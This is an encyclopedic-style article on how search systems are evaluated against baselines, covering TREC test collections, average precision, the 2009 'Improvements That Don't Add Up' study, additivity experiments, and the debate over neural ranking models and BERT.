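# "Improvements That Don't Add Up": weak baselines and claims of progress in search and machine learning

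## How search systems are compared, and why the baseline matters

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies how a program can search a large set of documents and put the ones most useful for a question first. Nobody can predict how accurate a search system will be before running it, as Sanderson (2010) points out in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, so researchers show that a new idea works by measuring it against an existing method, called the baseline. How large the improvement looks therefore depends on which baseline they choose. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) reviewed a decade of published search experiments and found dozens of reported gains but little evidence that search had improved. Critics have since made a similar complaint about machine learning. The complaint is that researchers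 compare new methods with weak baselines, meaning methods that score well below the best results known at the time.

### Test collections and TREC

The task is ad-hoc retrieval. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, give the example of a researcher searching a library, where the system has the library's holdings in advance but not the question. It returns a list of documents, ranked from most to least likely to be relevant. Harman, in *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)*, contrasts this with a news clipping service, where the questions stay the same and the documents keep changing.

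Researchers usually test search systems on a test collection rather than on live users. A test collection has a set of documents, a set of topics, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which topic. A topic is a statement of what somebody wants to know. One from 1995 concerned the chances of Quebec's separatists winning independence from Canada. Many topics have three parts: a title of a few words, a one-sentence description, and a longer narrative that sets out what counts as relevant. A system that uses all three has more information than one that uses only the title, so two systems' scores on the same topics are not always directly comparable.

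The relevance judgments take the most work. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon built a collection of 1,400 documents at Cranfield in England, and his students could check every document against every question. The first collections of the 1990s held between 500,000 and a million documents, too many to check this way. The standard solution is pooling, in which the top 100 documents from each competing system are merged, people judge those, and all other documents count as irrelevant. Harman reports that in the first year of this pooling, 33 sets of results could have produced 3,300 documents per topic, but they overlapped so much that the assessors had only 1,279 to read.

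One weakness of pooling is that a system gets no credit for a relevant document outside the pool. Justin Zobel, who later co-wrote the 2009 survey, tested how much this mattered. For each system that had contributed to a pool, he removed the relevant documents that it alone had found and scored it again. Soboroff and Awad report that, on one 1996 collection, these documents had accounted for 0.5% of a system's score on average and 3.5% at most. Assessors also disagree about relevance, but the ranking of systems stays fairly stable when the judgments change.

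Most of the collections discussed here come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1992. The organizers send out documents and topics, and each group returns one or more runs. A run is one system's set of ranked lists, with up to 1,000 documents per topic. NIST's assessors judge the pool, and the organizers score the runs. The ad-hoc task ran from 1992 to 1999 and grew from 18 groups to about 40. TREC continues today, and 73 groups took part in 2025. Researchers keep using the collections after the conference ends. Of 40 papers Sanderson examined from the 2004 meeting of SIGIR, a leading conference in the field, 28 used TREC collections.

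TREC also publishes the scores of the systems it tests. Its results for the 1999 conference, for example, gave each run its own page, with a chart comparing the run's score on each topic with the median of all runs. *Further reflections on TREC* (Sparck Jones, 2000) describes these published results as a major resource for later comparison. Anyone who tests a new method on an old TREC collection can look up the median and best runs and see where the new method would have placed.

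Each number holds only for its own set of topics, because some years' topics are harder than others. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) calls comparisons across years in effect invalid. The best of several dozen runs probably also owes something to luck. But the original participants didn't have the relevance judgments. Later researchers do, and can adjust their systems until their scores go up, which ought to make the old record easier to beat.

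### Scoring a ranked list

The score that matters most here is average precision (AP). Precision at rank $k$ is the share of the first $k$ documents that are relevant. To get AP for one query, take the precision at every rank where a relevant document turns up, add these values, and divide by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection:

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P(k)\cdot rel(k)$$

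Here $N$ is the length of the list, $P(k)$ is the precision at rank $k$, $rel(k)$ is 1 if the document at rank $k$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $R$ is the total number of relevant documents.

Suppose a query has three relevant documents and the system puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average precision (AP) is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72. A second query has two relevant documents, at ranks 2 and 4, so its AP is (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over the queries, here 0.61.

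Mistakes near the top of the ranking lower AP the most. If the first query's highest-ranked relevant document slips from rank 1 to rank 2, AP drops from 0.72 to 0.56, whereas if its last one slips from 6 to 7, AP only drops to 0.70. TREC's *Common Evaluation Measures* assigns a precision of zero to any relevant document that the system never returns, so missing one also lowers AP. If the first query had a fourth relevant document that the system failed to find, its AP would be 0.54.

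Real scores are much lower than these. The Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives a MAP of 0.2553 for a representative good system from the 1999 TREC. A single system's AP can easily range from 0.1 on one query to 0.7 on another, so an average over a handful of queries is very unreliable. TREC generally uses 50 topics.

### Before, after and significance

In a typical paper, researchers measure a search system's MAP on a test collection, add their idea, and measure again. They then run a significance test on the difference between the "before" and "after" scores.

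The "before" system is often some version of BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, repeated words count for more up to a point, and the score is adjusted for the document's length. A common addition is query expansion, in which the system searches once, adds some words from the top-ranked documents to the query, and searches again. A query about cars may then pick up "automobile". *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a 2009 workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, mentions a setup of the free search engine Terrier that combines BM25 with query expansion, using ten terms from the top three documents.

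Methods like these have adjustable settings, such as how heavily BM25 penalizes long documents. Choosing the settings that score best is called tuning, and careful researchers do it on data kept separate from the final test. If researchers tune the new method but leave the baseline at its default settings, part of the gap between the two methods' scores comes from the tuning.

A significance test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. When that probability, $p$, is below 0.05 (or 0.01, by a stricter standard), researchers call the difference significant. Sanderson works through a pair of runs from the 1999 TREC with MAPs of 0.281 and 0.324. The lower-scoring run matched or slightly beat the other on 16 of the 50 topics, but the overall pattern was consistent enough for a t-test, the most familiar of these tests, to give $p =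 0.002$. Another pair, with MAPs of 0.324 and 0.373, had a gap of about the same size, but the results varied so much from topic to topic that it was much harder to tell which run was better. The averages alone would not have revealed this difference between the two pairs, which is a good reason to run the test.

A significant result shows that a method beat a particular baseline on a particular set of topics, and that luck in the choice of topics is an unlikely explanation. It does not show that the method beats the best existing system, because the test compares only the new method's AP on each topic with the baseline's. A paper can therefore report an improvement from 0.20 to 0.23 with an excellent $p$-value on a collection where, years earlier, another system scored 0.30. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that even a significant improvement on a poor baseline should not be enough to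 get a paper published, since it does not prove that the method would help a more competitive system.

Researchers can still have good reasons to use a simple baseline. The effect of one component is easier to see when the system has few others. The strongest system may also be unavailable. Kharazmi and colleagues note a growing worry among researchers that the state of the art depends on commercial secrets or private data. The choice of baseline would not matter if an idea that helps a weak system could be relied on to help a strong one by about as much.

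### Additivity

A technique is additive if it improves systems that already contain other improvements, as well as the system it was first tried on. This matters because good search systems combine many techniques. BM25 came from one such system, Okapi. For the 1994 TREC, the organizers removed the part of the topics that had been the most useful source of query words. *Okapi at TREC-3* reports that query expansion, passage retrieval and new weighting formulas together made up for much of the loss.

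Suppose a plain search system has a MAP of 0.20 and, among other faults, misses documents that say "automobile" when the query says "car". Three research groups try to fix this fault separately. One adds synonyms from a dictionary, another expands the query with words from the top-ranked documents, and the third maps words to broader concepts before matching them. Each group raises MAP from 0.20 to 0.23, finds the gain significant and publishes.

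Suppose all three techniques find the same missed documents. Once the dictionary has found them, the other two techniques add nothing, so a system that combines all three scores 0.23 rather than the 0.29 we would get by adding up their separate gains. Each paper's claim is true and its results can be reproduced, but together the three techniques improve the score by only 0.03.

It could have gone differently. If one technique had dealt with synonyms, another with plurals and the last with phrases like "nuclear waste", they would have been finding different documents, and the combined score might have come out somewhere near 0.29. (Probably not exactly there, since the newly found documents compete with one another for the top ranks.)

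The papers alone don't distinguish the two cases, because in both, each of the three papers reports a rise from 0.20 to 0.23 with a small $p$. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to add one of the techniques to a system that already has the others, which none of the three groups did. An easier check is to look up the best score on record for those topics. If it was 0.30, none of the papers produced a system as good as one that already existed, however well the three techniques might work together.

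### What the field believed

Before 2009 most retrieval researchers assumed that their improvements were adding up. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as a tenet of their community that small steps, along with larger innovations such as query expansion, had "gradually improved the effectiveness of search systems". *TREC* (2007), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gave this belief some support by putting the state of the art at double what it had been when the TREC conference began. But tests on Cornell University's SMART search engine had already shown roughly that doubling by 1998, so it was not evidence of progress in the ten years that followed.

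Individual papers could not have revealed the lack of overall improvement either, because authors hardly ever publish an "after" score that is lower than the "before". A decade of real progress and a decade of finding the same documents over and over would both produce many papers reporting significant improvements. Most researchers reported only their own experiments, and Armstrong and colleagues blame this habit for the field's failure to notice that results were not improving overall. In the neighbouring field of speech recognition, researchers charted their community's accuracy over many years, according to Kharazmi and colleagues. Lin (2018) describes how authors in language processing copy a table of earlier results from paper to paper and add their own line at the bottom, whereas retrieval researchers commonly chose their own points of comparison. To see whether retrieval had improved,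 somebody would have to collect the scores from ten years of papers by hand and plot them against the best scores on record at TREC.

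## The 2009 study: what it counted, found and proposed

Four computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, Timothy Armstrong, Alistair Moffat, William Webber and Justin Zobel, carried out this study in 2009. They presented early results at a workshop in Boston in July and the full study at CIKM, the Conference on Information and Knowledge Management, in Hong Kong in November.

### The survey

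Armstrong and colleagues went through every SIGIR paper from 1998 to 2008 and every CIKM paper from 2004 to 2008. They chose SIGIR because researchers first present a large share of new search techniques there, and CIKM because it had recently become another significant venue. They kept the papers that gave scores for ad-hoc retrieval on TREC collections. The collections included the original ad-hoc ones, the Web collections, the very large Terabyte collections, and those of the Robust track, which focused on topics that earlier systems had handled badly.

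"Improvements That Don't Add Up" took two measures from each paper, MAP and precision at rank 10. No other measure appeared often enough over the 11 years to allow a comparison. It also noted which scores belonged to the baseline and which to the new method.

The number of papers differs slightly between versions of the study. The workshop version has 108 papers: 87 from SIGIR and 21 from CIKM. Hager's 2024 lecture slides on reproducibility, *Improvements That Add Up*, give the final paper's count as 106 (85 and 21), and Kharazmi and colleagues also say 106. Ninety of the 108 were about improving search results, eight were about speed or other kinds of efficiency, and five were about searching across several separate collections. The other five gave scores without making a clear claim. So for about one paper in six, a mediocre MAP proves little, because the researchers weren't mainly trying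 to raise it. Four of the 108 shared authors with the survey.

Armstrong and colleagues then plotted MAP against year of publication, with a separate chart for each test collection. Each experiment appears as a cross for the baseline, joined by a line to a point for the new method. Horizontal lines mark the scores of the original TREC runs, including the best and the median. Separate charts avoid the problem that some years' topics are harder than others. A 1999 paper and a 2008 paper that both used the TREC 7 collection, from 1998, searched the same documents for the same topics, so their scores are comparable (with an important exception, discussed below).

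If search was improving, the points should rise from left to right. The crosses should rise too, a few years later, as researchers adopt each other's improved systems as baselines.

### What the charts showed

On TREC 7, which Armstrong and colleagues present as typical of the ad-hoc collections, neither showed a clear trend up or down in ten years. Most scores fluctuated within the upper half of the range that TREC participants had achieved in 1998. A paper's final score depended more on its baseline than on the year it came out. A paper with a low baseline usually had a low final score, even if it appeared in 2008 and could have drawn on ten years of other people's improvements.

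In the full paper, Armstrong and colleagues report that many baselines, and some of the improved systems, scored below the median system originally submitted to TREC. Even in 2008, many new methods tested on old collections scored below the median TREC system from a decade earlier.

The workshop version lists only three papers that beat the best automatic TREC run, meaning the best run produced without a person adjusting the queries. A 1998 paper on query expansion did so on the TREC 4 collection. The other two, from 2005 and 2007, came from overlapping teams and between them beat the best automatic runs on four collections. One was about identifying the intended meaning of ambiguous query words, and the other was about recognizing noun phrases in queries.

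The best run is a harsh standard, since luck may have helped it, but Armstrong and colleagues still find it surprising that the old winners remain unbeaten after so many papers claiming significant gains. Comparing baselines with the median gives stronger evidence that they are weak, because luck can't explain why a baseline falls below it.

 

The exception was topic distillation, a task in the 2003 Web track in which the system has to find the key pages on a broad subject instead of every relevant document. Published scores on it kept improving after 2003, which shows that the survey's method could detect progress where there was some. The task was fairly new, so researchers probably had more easy gains left to find than in ad-hoc retrieval.

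The survey also found that the 108 papers used 83 different versions of only 11 base collections, which had made the lack of progress harder to see. Researchers dropped some topics or documents, or merged parts of several collections. A score on half of a collection can't be compared with TREC's published scores for the whole, or with another paper's score on a different half. Reviewers would often have had nothing to check a paper's score against.

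Strong baselines were readily available. The free search engine Terrier had a MAP of 0.248 on TREC 7, and only four results published since its release in 2005 were higher. The comparison slightly favors Terrier, because its score came from a later version (2.2) and from queries that used both the title and the description of each topic, while some of the papers used titles alone. Still, by downloading Terrier, many researchers could have had a better baseline than the one they used, and in many cases a better system than the one they proposed.

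### Measuring TREC against fixed systems

Published papers might give a misleading picture of the field. Perhaps the best groups were improving their systems and entering them in TREC, while conferences published many experiments on simpler ones. A companion paper from 2009, *Has adhoc retrieval improved since 1994?*, also by Armstrong, Moffat, Webber and Zobel, looked at the TREC runs themselves.

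Here "Improvements That Don't Add Up" couldn't hold the collection fixed, because each year's participants had searched for a different set of topics, so it held the search systems fixed instead. It ran five publicly available systems, in 17 configurations in all, on nine TREC collections dating from 1994 to 2005. It could then measure how far ahead of the same 17 configurations each year's original participants were.

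Suppose the fixed systems average 0.20 on the 1994 topics and 0.30 on the 2005 topics, while the top TREC run scores 0.30 in 1994 and 0.40 in 2005. The top score has gone up by 0.10, but so has the score of systems that didn't change, so the likely explanation is that the later topics were easier. Zobel, Webber and colleagues (2011), in *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure*, call this kind of adjustment standardization. In its basic form, it replaces a system's score $s$ on topic $t$ with

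$$z = \frac{s - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference systems' scores on that topic. A $z$ of 1 means that the system did one standard deviation better than the typical reference system, whether the topic was easy or hard.

Armstrong and colleagues found no overall improvement in either the median or the top TREC runs, even after allowing for several possible confounds. This evidence is separate from the survey because it doesn't depend on which baselines researchers chose for their papers. However, if some of the strongest groups stopped entering TREC, or put their effort into other tasks after the original ad-hoc task ended in 1999, the runs could have stayed level while the best systems elsewhere improved.

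### The additivity experiment

The title of the CIKM paper suggests that the published improvements overlap, so that combining them would achieve little. Armstrong and colleagues tested something close to this using Indri, a research search engine whose components can be switched on and off. Kharazmi and colleagues list the techniques they tried:

- ignoring very common words such as "the" (stop words)
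- treating forms of a word such as "search" and "searching" as the same (stemming)
- query expansion
- favouring documents in which the query words appear close together
- matching whole phrases
- smoothing, which adjusts the estimates of how often a document uses each word, so that one missing query word doesn't rule it out

The question is how much a technique helps when others are already switched on. If $S$ is the set of techniques in use and $t$ is the one being added, its gain is

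$$\Delta(t \mid S) = MAP(S \cup \{t\}) - MAP(S)$$

For an additive technique, this gain stays about the same whatever else is switched on.

Despite the paper's title, the gains were additive on average. But how much a technique helped depended on which others were switched on, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that "additivity needs to be confirmed in individual cases". They recommended testing a new technique on a range of configurations.

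If techniques add up on average, ten years of them should have raised the scores, but they didn't. One possible explanation is that nobody combined them. If each research group only adds its own idea to a plain system, scores will stay level even when all the ideas are compatible. The baselines didn't rise either, which fits this explanation well.

Another possibility is that the techniques in the Indri experiment were unusually good. Stemming and query expansion were classics, which had lasted because they helped many different systems. The experiment did not include the new techniques from the surveyed papers, and these may have overlapped more. (Kharazmi and colleagues later tested some newer techniques and found that they almost never improved strong systems.)

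Some of the published gains may also have been smaller than they looked. Zobel and colleagues point out that 50 topics, the usual number at TREC, are enough to reliably detect only relatively large effects. They worry mainly that researchers couldn't prove small but real improvements. But using so few topics also makes the published figures for small improvements too high on average, because these improvements tend to reach significance only when the chosen topics happen to favor them. We can't tell from the 2009 experiments how much each of these explanations contributed.

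### The problem with query length

In 2016 Kharazmi and colleagues re-examined the survey's charts and found that they made it easy to compare results unfairly. Experiments with title-only queries and those with longer queries had different symbols but shared the same axes. The line at the top of each chart, which almost no result crossed, usually came from a TREC run that had used the full text of the topics.

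Suppose the best TREC run scored a MAP of 0.30 using full topics, and the best run using only titles scored 0.25. A researcher who uses only titles and raises MAP from 0.22 to 0.27 has beaten every TREC system that did the same. But on the chart, the result is well below the top line and looks like another failure.

Kharazmi and colleagues redrew the charts using only title queries and compared them with the best title-only TREC run, which changed the results considerably. On every collection they re-plotted, researchers had beaten that run more than once, and on two collections most of the published results beat it. Some researchers had also used strong baselines and improved on them.

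The correction has weaknesses too. The CIKM paper didn't define "short", "medium" and "long" topics, so Kharazmi and colleagues had to infer the meanings. When a paper didn't give its query length, they assumed it used titles only. If some of those papers used longer queries, the new charts make their results look better than they were. Hindsight helps with title queries as much as with long ones, so beating a record set years earlier is still a modest achievement.

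Even so, the correction rules out the strongest reading of the 2009 study, that ad-hoc search had not improved at all. Kharazmi and colleagues complain that later authors sometimes cite the study as having shown this. Armstrong and colleagues were partly responsible, because in the workshop version they had said there was "no overall gain", though in the abstract of the CIKM paper they wrote only of "little evidence of improvement".

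The finding about weak baselines holds up better. Kharazmi and colleagues agree that the field was willing to publish comparisons with baselines that were sometimes very weak, and changing the top line on a chart doesn't make those baselines stronger. The correction also doesn't affect the 83 versions of the collections or the companion study, which used different evidence. A result above the old title-only record shows that somebody built a better system, but not that other researchers later built on it.

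### The proposed remedies

Armstrong and colleagues saw the problem as a failure of experimental method across the field, and most of their remedies were meant to make weak results easier to spot. They wanted researchers to report the best previous results on a collection and to use standard, publicly available systems as baselines. Researchers should also test new techniques on several collections and add them to several search systems, they argued. Finally, they wanted the community to repeat surveys like theirs regularly so that someone would notice if progress stopped again.

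To make this practical, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues built a website and demonstrated it at SIGIR (*EvaluatIR*, 2009). It stored runs from many test collections. A researcher could upload a new run, have it scored, and compare it with the stored runs using a range of statistical methods. Readers and reviewers could use the same archive to check a published claim.

Keeping the full ranked lists has two advantages over keeping a table of scores. The lists provide the results for each topic that a significance test needs, so a researcher can use them to test a new method against the best system on record instead of their own baseline. The lists also remain useful when the field changes its measures. As Zobel and colleagues note, researchers moved from precision to average precision and then to newer measures, and nobody can calculate a new measure for an old system without its original output.

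The authors acknowledged that their proposals, taken at face value, would mean that "many current papers would not be publishable". Few new methods seemed able to compete with the established systems, so a researcher who made the comparison openly would risk immediate rejection.

That may be part of why EvaluatIR did not catch on. By October 2011, two years after the launch, Zobel and colleagues wrote that uptake of the site and of DIRECT, a similar service, appeared slow. They gave no reason, but a researcher who uploaded a run was volunteering for a harder comparison than reviewers required, while competitors could still choose their own baselines. They also thought, in hindsight, that TREC and its sister organizations should have charted progress themselves.

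The regular surveys didn't happen either, at least at first. When Kharazmi and colleagues searched the literature in 2015, including 76 papers that cited the 2009 study, they found no other survey of how strong researchers' baselines were. They do credit the study with encouraging workshops and conference sessions on reproducible experiments.

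## Tests in search research, 2010 to 2022, and the dispute over neural ranking

After 2009, some researchers asked whether search scores had stopped rising because search engines were already about as good as they could get. Trotman and Keeler argued in *Ad Hoc IR* (2011) that they were, by comparing BM25 with people. Assessors disagree about relevance, so one person's choices score less than a perfect 1 when measured against another's. It would be hard for a search engine to do much better than that.

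Trotman and Keeler used collections that two people had judged separately. They took the documents the second person considered relevant, put them in 10,000 random orders, and averaged the AP of those orders, calculated from the first person's judgments. On a 1997 TREC collection and two smaller ones, they found no significant difference between this average and BM25's score.

This evidence is thin. The two smaller collections had only five and four topics judged by two people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. On the TREC collection, Trotman and Keeler found a significant difference when they swapped the roles of the two people. On a 1995 collection the people clearly beat BM25, though Trotman and Keeler attribute this to the small and biased selection of documents they judged.

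They also point out that at TREC in 1995 and 1997, runs with human help did about as well as fully automatic ones. That was not true in 1999, when the best run with human help had a MAP of 0.469 and the best automatic run had 0.330, according to Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*

An experiment by Cummins and others, also from 2011, suggested that there was plenty of room for improvement. According to Kharazmi and colleagues, Cummins's group searched for the ideal combination of query words for each topic and found queries that nearly doubled a baseline system's MAP. This shows that the documents and the scoring method weren't what kept scores down. Nobody can find these queries without knowing which documents are relevant, though, so the experiment doesn't explain how to build a better search engine.

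### Adding new techniques to strong systems

Kharazmi and colleagues then tested whether newer techniques were additive. They chose diversification, which reorders search results so that the top of the list covers several meanings or aspects of a query. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the animal or the car, so a diversified list has both near the top. Diversification reorders a list that another system has produced, so it can be added to almost any search system.

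They applied it to 71 runs from TREC's Web track of 2009 to 2011, none of which had used it before. Their main measure was α-nDCG, which gives a document more credit for covering aspects that the documents above it have missed. By this measure, 19 of the original runs were weak, 42 medium and 10 strong.

Kharazmi and colleagues tested six diversification techniques. Three of them need a list of the query's subtopics, and the researchers tried each of these with two lists, TREC's own and one from the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites. This made nine variants in all.

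With TREC's official subtopics, a technique called xQuAD significantly improved 94.7% of the weak runs, 59.5% of the medium runs and 10% of the strong runs (one of ten). The six variants without official subtopics significantly improved none of the strong runs, and five of them made between 20% and 80% of the strong runs significantly worse. One of those five significantly improved 42% of the weak runs, so a researcher who tested it only on weak runs might well have published it as an advance.

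Kharazmi and colleagues checked whether the strong runs were already too diverse to improve. They used the relevance judgments to put each run's top 100 documents in the best possible order. These ideal lists scored 24% higher on average than the diversified ones, and both strong and weak runs had room for improvement.

They also found that testing on many weak systems mostly couldn't replace testing on a strong one. If a technique improved at least three-quarters of the weak runs, they could predict only that it probably wouldn't harm a strong one. Yet none of the seven diversification papers they looked at from SIGIR between 2010 and 2012 had used a baseline from the strong group.

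Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017), in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*, repeated the experiment and got similar results, but they thought the techniques had not had a fair chance. xQuAD builds its list one document at a time. It gives each remaining document $d$ the score

$$(1-\lambda)\,P(d \mid q) + \lambda \sum_{i} P(q_i \mid q)\,P(d \mid q_i) \prod_{d_j \in S} \bigl(1 - P(d_j \mid q_i)\bigr)$$

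The first term is the document's relevance to the query $q$. The second is its relevance to each subtopic $q_i$, weighted by the subtopic's importance and reduced if the documents already chosen, $S$, cover that subtopic well. $\lambda$ sets the weight of diversity relative to relevance.

Kharazmi and colleagues had used $\lambda = 0.9$ for every run, which leaves only a tenth of the weight for relevance to the query. That does little harm when the original ranking is poor, but it gives too little weight to the good information in a strong system's ranking. Akcay and colleagues therefore tuned $\lambda$ separately for each run on some of the topics and tested it on the others. The score of the best of the ten strong runs fell from 0.569 to 0.538 with $\lambda = 0.9$, but rose to 0.580 with $\lambda$ tuned for that run.

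With this tuning, xQuAD significantly improved seven of the ten strong runs, up from three. On a second measure of diversity, it significantly improved three of eight, up from one. None of the runs became significantly worse.

Akcay and colleagues wrote to the original team and found another problem: the team had calculated each document's relevance with BM25 instead of using the strong system's own scores. When Akcay and colleagues also used BM25, xQuAD significantly improved only three of the ten strong runs, even with separate tuning.

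Their reply is convincing about xQuAD, but it leaves much of the 2016 result unrefuted. They tested only techniques that used TREC's official subtopics, and those had not harmed strong runs before. A real search engine would not have such a good list of subtopics, because TREC's drew on the relevance judgments. The numbers are also small, and nine of the ten strong runs came from the same year and so used the same 50 topics. Still, the reply shows that poor tuning doesn't always favor a new technique, and can make a useful one look useless on a strong baseline.

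### Lin's essay on the "neural hype"

By then many researchers had turned to neural ranking models, neural networks that score how well a document answers a query. These models represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, so they can in principle match "car" with "automobile". Usually a simpler method such as BM25 first finds a set of documents, and the neural model then reorders them.

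In December 2018, Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, questioned whether neural ranking models had improved ordinary document search at all. His paper, *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, compared the results of two unnamed neural papers from the previous two months with those of well-tuned older methods. Both papers had used Robust04, a 2004 TREC collection with 249 judged topics. Lin considered it a good test because it has many topics and fairly complete judgments.

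One of the papers, which called its baselines "very strong", reported that its neural model raised AP from 0.238, for BM25, to 0.272. Lin tuned BM25 and added RM3, a common form of query expansion, and got 0.299 on the same training and test split of the topics.

Tuning explains only part of this gap. Tuned BM25 scored 0.253 without RM3, which is 0.015 above the paper's version, and adding RM3 raised the score by another 0.046. The baseline was weak mainly because it left out query expansion, which researchers had used for decades.

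The other paper used a well-tuned baseline and also compared its model with query expansion. Its best neural model scored 0.2971. Lin got 0.2973 by building the query expansion on BM25 instead of the paper's ranking formula.

Lin acknowledged that two papers can't show how common the problem was. He also noted that the paper with the weaker baseline had focused on a different collection and had improved on earlier neural models.

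A more serious objection is that neural models need a lot of training data. Search companies have huge records of searches and clicks, and a model trained on these might do far better. Lin found this plausible, but pointed out that academics can't repeat such experiments. He also argued that if neural models really captured meaning, as some claimed, they shouldn't need click records to beat methods that match words.

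Lin blamed incentives for the persistence of weak baselines. A researcher who uses a strong baseline publishes less for the same work, so it is rational to choose a weak one as long as everybody else does. He suggested that conference organizers stop accepting plain keyword methods as competitive baselines. He also wanted a public leaderboard that, unlike EvaluatIR, would run each system's code on hidden test data.

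He also thought the old methods still had plenty of room to improve. With the best single group of settings for all topics, BM25 with RM3 reached an AP of 0.302 on Robust04. Choosing the best settings for each topic raised this to 0.440, though that higher score, like Cummins's ideal queries, depends on knowing the answers in advance.

### A survey of 109 papers

Lin and three colleagues followed the essay with a more systematic test, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019). They searched 11 conferences and journals for every paper from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on Robust04, and added a few from elsewhere. They found 109 papers with usable AP scores, 18 of which used neural methods.

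In 36 of the papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median TREC run from 2004 for title-only queries. Using the title-only median avoids much of the unfairness in the 2009 charts. In 65 papers (60%), the paper's best result was below BM25 with RM3 at its default settings. This was slightly more common among neural papers (12 of 18) than among the rest. Only six papers beat TREC's best run, which scored 0.333.

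The scores showed no clear upward trend. The highest, 0.369, dated from 2009 and came from a method that merges the rankings of several systems, which makes it hard for a single model to match. Some of the 109 papers also weren't trying to raise AP, because they were about speed or other matters. But the researchers had favored the papers somewhat by taking the best baseline when a paper explicitly named more than one.

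They then added five neural models to Lin's strong baseline. The combined score was a weighted average of the neural model's score and the score from BM25 with RM3:

$$score = \alpha \cdot score_{neural} + (1-\alpha) \cdot score_{RM3}$$

Only one model, DRMM, made a significant difference, raising AP from 0.3033 to 0.3152. The other four ended up between 0.2995 and 0.3051. (The baseline is slightly higher than in Lin's essay because his group had improved its software.)

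DRMM's original paper had reported a gain of 0.024 over plain BM25, from 0.255 to 0.279. Over the strong baseline, the gain was 0.012. This suggests that about half of the improvement remained, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different software.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested one software package's versions of the models and had trained them only on TREC's relevance judgments. The first limitation turned out not to matter much. In *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) report that another team tested more neural models with completely different software and got the same result. The next generation of models showed that the shortage of training data mattered more.

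### BERT

In October 2018, two months before Lin's essay appeared, Google introduced BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Because of this training, BERT needs far fewer relevance judgments to learn to rank documents.

The first big result came in January 2019 on MS MARCO, a collection of passages from web pages with real queries from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Its usual measure takes 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if there isn't one in the top ten, and averages this over the queries. Microsoft's BM25 baseline scored 0.165 and the best earlier system, which was also neural, scored 0.281. BERT scored 0.359. So even before BERT, a neural model had far outperformed BM25 when it had a large collection to learn from, which fits the objection about training data. (BM25 was a weak baseline here too, but 0.281 had been the top score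 on the public leaderboard.)

Robust04 was a harder test because it had few training examples. Its documents were also too long for BERT, and its relevance judgments covered whole documents, not individual sentences. Yang, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, got around the last two problems by having BERT score each sentence separately. They trained it on tweets that TREC's assessors had judged for relevance, since tweets are about as short as sentences. Then they combined the scores of each document's highest-scoring sentences with its original score from BM25 and RM3.

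This raised AP from 0.3033 to 0.3278, with $p < 10^{-7}$. Lin had used the same division of topics in his essay, and Yang and colleagues had added DRMM to the same baseline. BERT's gain was about twice DRMM's, but it depended on the training data. AP reached only 0.310 when they trained BERT on question-answering data instead of tweets.

| System on Robust04 | AP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 in one of the 2018 papers | 0.238 | Lin |
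| Median TREC run, title only | 0.258 | Yang and colleagues |
| Neural model in the same 2018 paper | 0.272 | Lin |
| BM25 with RM3, tuned | 0.303 | Yang and colleagues |
| The same with DRMM | 0.315 | Yang and colleagues |
| The same with BERT | 0.328 | Yang, Zhang and Lin |
| Best TREC run, 2004 | 0.333 | Yang and colleagues |
| Best published score, 2009 | 0.369 | Yang and colleagues |

As the table shows, BERT's first score on Robust04 was still below the best run of 2004. Other groups soon found further gains. Dai and Callan, in *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019), report that BERT beat their baselines on Robust04 by about 10% with title queries and 20% with one-sentence descriptions. Keyword methods get little from small words such as "where" and "are", but BERT could use them to interpret the sentence. According to Voorhees and colleagues,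 models of this kind had beaten TREC's best run on Robust04 before long.

In the December 2019 issue of the newsletter that had carried his essay, Lin published a retraction, *The neural hype, justified!* He wrote that, after a year of exciting progress, he wanted to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". In a Japanese article about the retraction, *Jimmy Lin: The Neural Hype, Justified! A Recantation*, Keyaki (2022) explains that Lin now accepted that BERT and related models had substantially improved search, and thanked Google for releasing BERT's code and trained models. Four of the papers Lin cited had applied BERT or similar models to document search that year, two of them from his own group.

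Lin had changed his mind about what neural networks could do for search, but the baselines in the older papers were still weak. In their 2020 book, he and his co-authors still cite the finding that most neural models before BERT could not beat well-tuned query expansion on Robust04. BERT's success also suggests that strong baselines don't hinder real progress, because its improvement was large enough to show against one within months.

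### Are old collections fair to new models?

Rau and Kamps (2022) note in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* that the large gains from neural models had mainly appeared on MS MARCO and a related TREC task, which are set up in an unusual way. Checking these gains on older TREC collections would help, but some researchers thought those collections would be unfair to neural models. A neural model might find relevant documents with quite different wording and get no credit for them because they had never been in the pool of judged documents.

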